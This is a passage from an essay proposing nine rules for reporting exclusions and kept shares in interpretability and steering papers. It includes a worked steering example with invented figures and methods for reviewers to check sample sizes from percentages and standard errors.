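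Journal endorsement of reporting guidelines may achieve little on its own. More than a thousand journals recommend the ARRIVE guidelines, but *The ARRIVE guidelines 2.0* reports that the expected improvement in reporting did not happen. In *Effect of Exercise on Breast Cancer*, a review of animal experiments, 21% of the studies described exclusion criteria, 19% accounted for excluded animals or data, and 38% gave exact group sizes for each analysis. Some of those experiments may predate the guidelines, so the figures describe common practice rather than the guidelines' effect.

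Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) describe the improvement in psychology's methods as dramatic. However, they helped start the reform they are judging, and many other reforms happened in the same years.

The best precedent for interpretability comes from NeurIPS. Kapoor and colleagues report that about half of the papers submitted in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce their results. The conference then introduced a checklist that recommended including them but didn't require it, and the share rose to more than 75% in 2019. Sharing code was already becoming more common, so the checklist may not explain all of the increase. Still, the increase suggests that machine learning researchers will respond to a direct question at submission.

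### Nine proposed rules

The following rules are proposals for interpretability and steering papers. Several adapt requirements from the checklists above. The rules on bounds, common sets and filter controls go further by requiring extra analysis as well as disclosure.

| Proposed rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Write and date the exclusion rules before seeing results | The team picks the rules that raise its score |
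| 2. Give a count and a reason at every stage | Readers can't work out the kept share |
| 3. Give the score with and without the exclusions | A high score depends on a filter and nobody notices |
| 4. Give worst-case bounds if nobody ran the excluded cases | Readers assume the missing cases resemble the scored ones |
| 5. Score all methods on one common set | A method ranks higher because it lost its hard cases |
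| 6. Put random or baseline candidates through the same filter | The method gets credit for what the filter did |
| 7. Use fresh cases to score anything selected by its results | Luck in the selection inflates the score |
| 8. Release the excluded items | Nobody can check the reasons or run the missing cases |
| 9. Name the population in the headline claim | Readers apply the score to cases the test left out |

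For the first rule, the team can register its plan with a public service or commit it to a public code repository, which records the date. Each exclusion rule should give a threshold, name the person or model that applies it, and state whether they can see the method's outputs. For example, "We remove prompts that two raters, who haven't seen any steered answers, both mark as incomplete" is specific enough for someone else to apply, but "We remove low-quality prompts" is not. If the team discovers a problem halfway through and adds a rule, it should report the new rule separately, with the date and the reason, and give the score without it.

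Counts for each stage depend on the order of the filters. Suppose a team removes 60 malformed prompts and then 90 that already get a formal answer, and that 20 of the malformed prompts also get a formal answer. In the opposite order, the team would report removing 110 already-formal prompts and 40 malformed ones. The same 350 prompts would remain, but readers would get a different idea of which filter matters. The team can avoid this by applying both filters to every prompt and publishing the overlap. It should also report counts separately for each model, method and type of case, because a total can hide that one type lost half of its cases.

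The third rule applies to excluded cases with results, such as incoherent answers, and the fourth to cases that nobody ran.

Under the fifth rule, a paper should first compare methods on the common set of cases. If a method can't run on some cases at all, the paper can add a second comparison.

A team can release the excluded items in one file with a row for every case drawn. Each row gives an identifier, the stage at which the case dropped out, the reason, and any output and score. The team should publish this file with the paper rather than promise to share it on request. Kapoor and colleagues cite a survey of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request, and 93% of them didn't. If prompts from real users are too private to release, the team can leave out the text and keep the reasons and scores, or restrict access to the full file. If the prompts come from a public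 dataset, their identifiers can replace the text.

### A steering study reported in full

In the formal-tone example, again with invented figures, the team draws 500 questions and counts each one as a success if the steered model gives a coherent formal answer.

| Stage | Removed | Remaining | Reason for removal | Steered before removal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions drawn | | 500 | | |
| Well-formed questions | 60 | 440 | Duplicate or incomplete | No |
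| Eligible questions | 90 | 350 | Already gets a formal answer without steering | No |
| Scored answers | 50 | 300 | Steered answer is incoherent | Yes |

Of the 300 scored answers, 240 are formal. The team can turn this into four different results:

| Cases covered | Calculation | Success rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored answers | 240/300 | 80% | How often is a steered answer formal, if it is coherent? |
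| Eligible questions, with incoherent answers as failures | 240/350 | 69% | How often does steering turn a casual answer into a usable formal one? |
| Well-formed questions | 240/440 to 330/440 | 55% to 75% | How often would steering give a usable formal answer to any well-formed question? |
| All questions drawn | 240/500 to 390/500 | 48% to 78% | How often would it do so for any question in the pool? |

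The last two rows are ranges because the team never steered the questions it removed in the first two stages. The upper limit counts all of those questions as successes, but the 50 incoherent answers count as failures in both limits because the team saw them fail.

The highest possible rate for all questions drawn is 78%, which assumes steering would have worked on all 150 missing questions. A paper that reported 80% as the rate for its pool would therefore be wrong however steering had performed on those questions.

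The 69% belongs in the headline, because the team set out to measure how well the vector changes casual answers. The abstract could put it this way:

"Of 500 questions drawn, 350 were well formed and got a casual answer without steering; the vector produced coherent formal answers to 240 of these (69%)."

The sentence contains the number drawn, the two conditions for inclusion, how incoherent answers were treated, and the result. The body of the paper can add the confidence interval, about 5 points either way, and the 80% for readers who want to know why steering fails. Of the 110 failures, 50 were incoherent and 60 were coherent but not formal, so both problems matter.

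The team could replace the widest range with a single number by steering the 150 missing questions, which would add about 43% to the 350 runs it has already done. Suppose it gets coherent formal answers to 72 of the 90 questions that were already formal and 18 of the 60 malformed ones. The rate over all 500 is then 330/500, or 66%. This rate alone doesn't measure the vector's effect, because the 72 answers might have been formal without steering. The 18 failures among the already-formal questions are more interesting, since steering may have spoiled answers that were fine before. The team could measure the effect on the whole pool by comparing the 66% with the rate over the same 500 questions without steering.

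### Checking someone else's score

A reviewer can start by writing down which cases the abstract's main claim seems to cover, then look for how many cases the authors drew, ran and scored for the main score, and how many succeeded. If the paper compares methods, it needs to give these counts for each one. If the authors chose among features, layers, steering strengths or concepts, the reviewer also needs to know how many they tried and whether the final score comes from cases that weren't used to make the choice.

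Authors often don't report the share of examples they kept, but publish enough to calculate it. The simplest way is to compare the number of results with the published size of the dataset. This comparison made the counts for RIEBench's nine types of edit usable. When authors keep only the prompts a model answers correctly, the share kept is the model's accuracy on the full set, provided that accuracy was measured with the same prompts and scoring.

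In a small test, a reader can sometimes work out the number of cases from the percentage alone. Suppose a paper starts with 50 prompts and reports a success rate of 83.8%. No number of successes out of 50 gives that figure, since 41 would be 82% and 42 would be 84%. The only sample size up to 50 that gives it is 37, with 31 successes, so 13 prompts are missing. This works only if each case is scored as a success or failure and the percentage is rounded correctly. With several hundred cases, too many fractions round to the same percentage to identify the sample size.

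For larger tests, the standard error is more useful. For a success rate p with standard error s, the number of cases is about

n = p(1 − p) / s²

An 80% success rate with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points implies (0.8 × 0.2)/0.023², or about 302 cases. Because the standard error is rounded, the true number could be anywhere from about 290 to 316. If the paper describes a test on "500 prompts", the score therefore covers only roughly 300 of them. When a paper gives a 95% confidence interval instead, dividing half its width by 1.96 gives the standard error. The formula gives the wrong answer if the standard error was calculated across repeated runs instead of across cases.

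Code is the best source when it is available. The reviewer can look for lines that drop rows, skip a case after an error, keep only scores above a threshold or take the first part of a list. Some exclusions are easy to miss because they have no visible filter. For example, the nanmean function in the Python library NumPy ignores missing values when it averages, so answers without a rating don't count towards the score. Printing the number of cases before and after each step shows where cases were dropped. If the paper comes with a results file, the reviewer may also be able to spot dropped cases from gaps in the case numbering, without running the code.

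If none of this works, the reviewer can ask for the number of exclusions. Conferences such as NeurIPS let authors respond to reviews, and a team that has kept its results should be able to count its exclusions in an hour.

### When the kept share is missing

Researchers who excluded nothing may not think to mention it, so a missing exclusion count isn't evidence of cherry-picking. A reported count may also look complete but omit some exclusions.

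The reviewer can still take the score as a result for the cases the authors scored, but can't extend it to a wider group. The reviewer can calculate how large the kept share would have to be for the wider claim to hold even if the method failed on every excluded case. If the score on the kept cases is K and the claim is that the method works on more than a share c of all cases, the kept share must exceed c/K. With a score of 80%, the claim "works on most prompts" is certain only if the authors kept more than 62.5% of the prompts. The reviewer can put that number in the review and ask whether the authors kept more.

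How much a missing count matters depends on the claim. An existence proof still holds if the authors tested the chosen example on fresh cases. A claim about typical performance should be narrower until the authors report the count. A small lead in a ranking of methods is the least trustworthy, because the share kept may differ between methods.

Asking for a narrower claim is usually better than recommending rejection. The experiment may be good, and changing "the vector makes the model formal" to "the vector makes most coherent answers formal" only requires editing one line.

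### Wording that covers too many cases

Certain phrases often appear where a claim goes beyond the cases behind it or where cases were filtered. They don't prove there is a problem, but each gives a reviewer something specific to check.

| Wording | What to check |
|---|---|
| "The vector controls formality" | Whether the score includes questions that already got formal answers, and incoherent outputs |
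| "The circuit explains the model's behaviour" | Whether the test included prompts the model answered wrongly |
| "Among valid responses" | What made a response invalid, and how many there were for each method |
| "Up to 90%" | How many settings the authors tried, and what the chosen one scored on new cases |
| "Representative examples" | Whether the authors drew them at random |
| "Following previous work, we filter..." | How many cases the filter removed for this model, which may differ from the earlier one |
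| "Our method generalises" | Whether the new cases went through the same filter as the old ones |

The title and abstract deserve the closest reading. Cohen and colleagues note that doctors may act on an abstract alone if they lack the time or access to read the full study. An engineer choosing a steering method may do the same. If the abstract reports a score of 80% and a table on page seven shows that the score covers 300 of 500 prompts, the paper has disclosed the exclusion, but many readers will never see it.

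### Objections to the rules

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) recalled that they had expected people to ignore their disclosure rule but not to oppose it. They found it hard to see how a scientist could object to describing a study accurately. Objections to the nine rules above are easier to understand, because some of them take real work to follow.

It is fair to object that some of these rules take too much work or money. Counting exclusions takes a few lines of code, computing bounds takes a minute, and wording the headline sentence takes a little thought. Running the excluded cases also takes little work for most steering tests. Same-filter controls take more, since the random candidates need the same runs and ratings as the real ones, which could double the bill for a judge model. If the excluded cases are too expensive to run, the team can audit a few of them or report bounds. It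 can also run the control with fewer candidates, as long as it reports how many passed. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that another checklist may seem burdensome, but answer that errors in this kind of research are widespread and will probably get worse if nobody intervenes. That argument supports the easy rules better than the demanding ones. Whether a team should follow the demanding ones depends on how much the paper's claim relies on the filter.

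Page limits are a weaker objection. NeurIPS allows nine pages of content, not counting the checklist and appendices, but the paper must stand on its own without the appendices. NeurIPS asks reviewers for its evaluations and datasets track to examine how authors selected their items, but doesn't require them to read the supplementary material. The headline sentence and the main counts therefore belong in the paper itself, where they take up about three lines. The full table of stages can go in the appendix, and the file of excluded items in the code repository.

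Researchers doing exploratory work can't write exclusion rules for a phenomenon they haven't found yet. Someone who spends a week steering a model with odd features and reading the results is doing useful research, and a fixed plan would get in the way. Percie du Sert and colleagues accept both exploratory and planned work and ask authors to state which kind they did, so that readers know whether a finding needs confirmation. NeurIPS similarly has a category for ideas too large to validate in one paper, although it still expects strong support for the claims in those papers. An exploratory paper doesn't need dated exclusion rules, but without them it shouldn't report a rate as if the exclusions had been set in advance.

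Some teams will follow the rules in form only. A team could look at its results, write the exclusion rules, and then commit them with an accurate date, which wouldn't show that the rules came before the results. It could also filter 500 questions down to 300, call the 300 "our dataset", and report that it excluded none. The second practice is probably more common and is often unintentional, since the person who cleaned the data may not be the one who wrote the paper. To prevent it, the count has to start from a source that others can check, such as a public dataset of known size or a logged draw from user requests. Reviewers can also open the file of excluded items and read twenty at random, which takes a few minutes and will show whether the items marked "malformed" fit the paper's description.

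Replication Index points out that once a paper has to carry a disclosure statement, researchers who dropped inconvenient data must either admit it or lie, whereas before they could leave it out. The same applies to interpretability and steering evaluations. Few people want to lie in print, so even an unenforced rule may help. But the rule won't last if authors lose publications for being honest. A reviewer who prefers an unexplained 80% to a carefully reported 69% gives the next team a reason to leave out its counts. NeurIPS instructs reviewers not to penalise authors for being honest about limitations, and they also shouldn't penalise a lower score that comes from counting every case.

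### A short version for exploratory papers

An exploratory paper can cover the essentials in four statements:

1. How many prompts, features, settings or models the authors looked at, even roughly.
2. How they chose the ones in the paper, and whether they had seen the results by then.
3. Whether the examples are the best ones, typical ones or a random draw.
4. What happened on fresh cases, or that nobody has tried any.

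For a steering feature, this might read: "We tried about 1,000 features on ten prompts each and present the one that worked best. We chose it after reading the outputs, and the three answers shown are among its clearest. On 100 new prompts, it produced a coherent formal answer to 46. We don't know how many other features would do as well."

A researcher who kept no log may not know exactly how many features they examined. A rough estimate, such as "several hundred, over about a week", is still worth including, because readers then know that the reported feature wasn't the first one tried.
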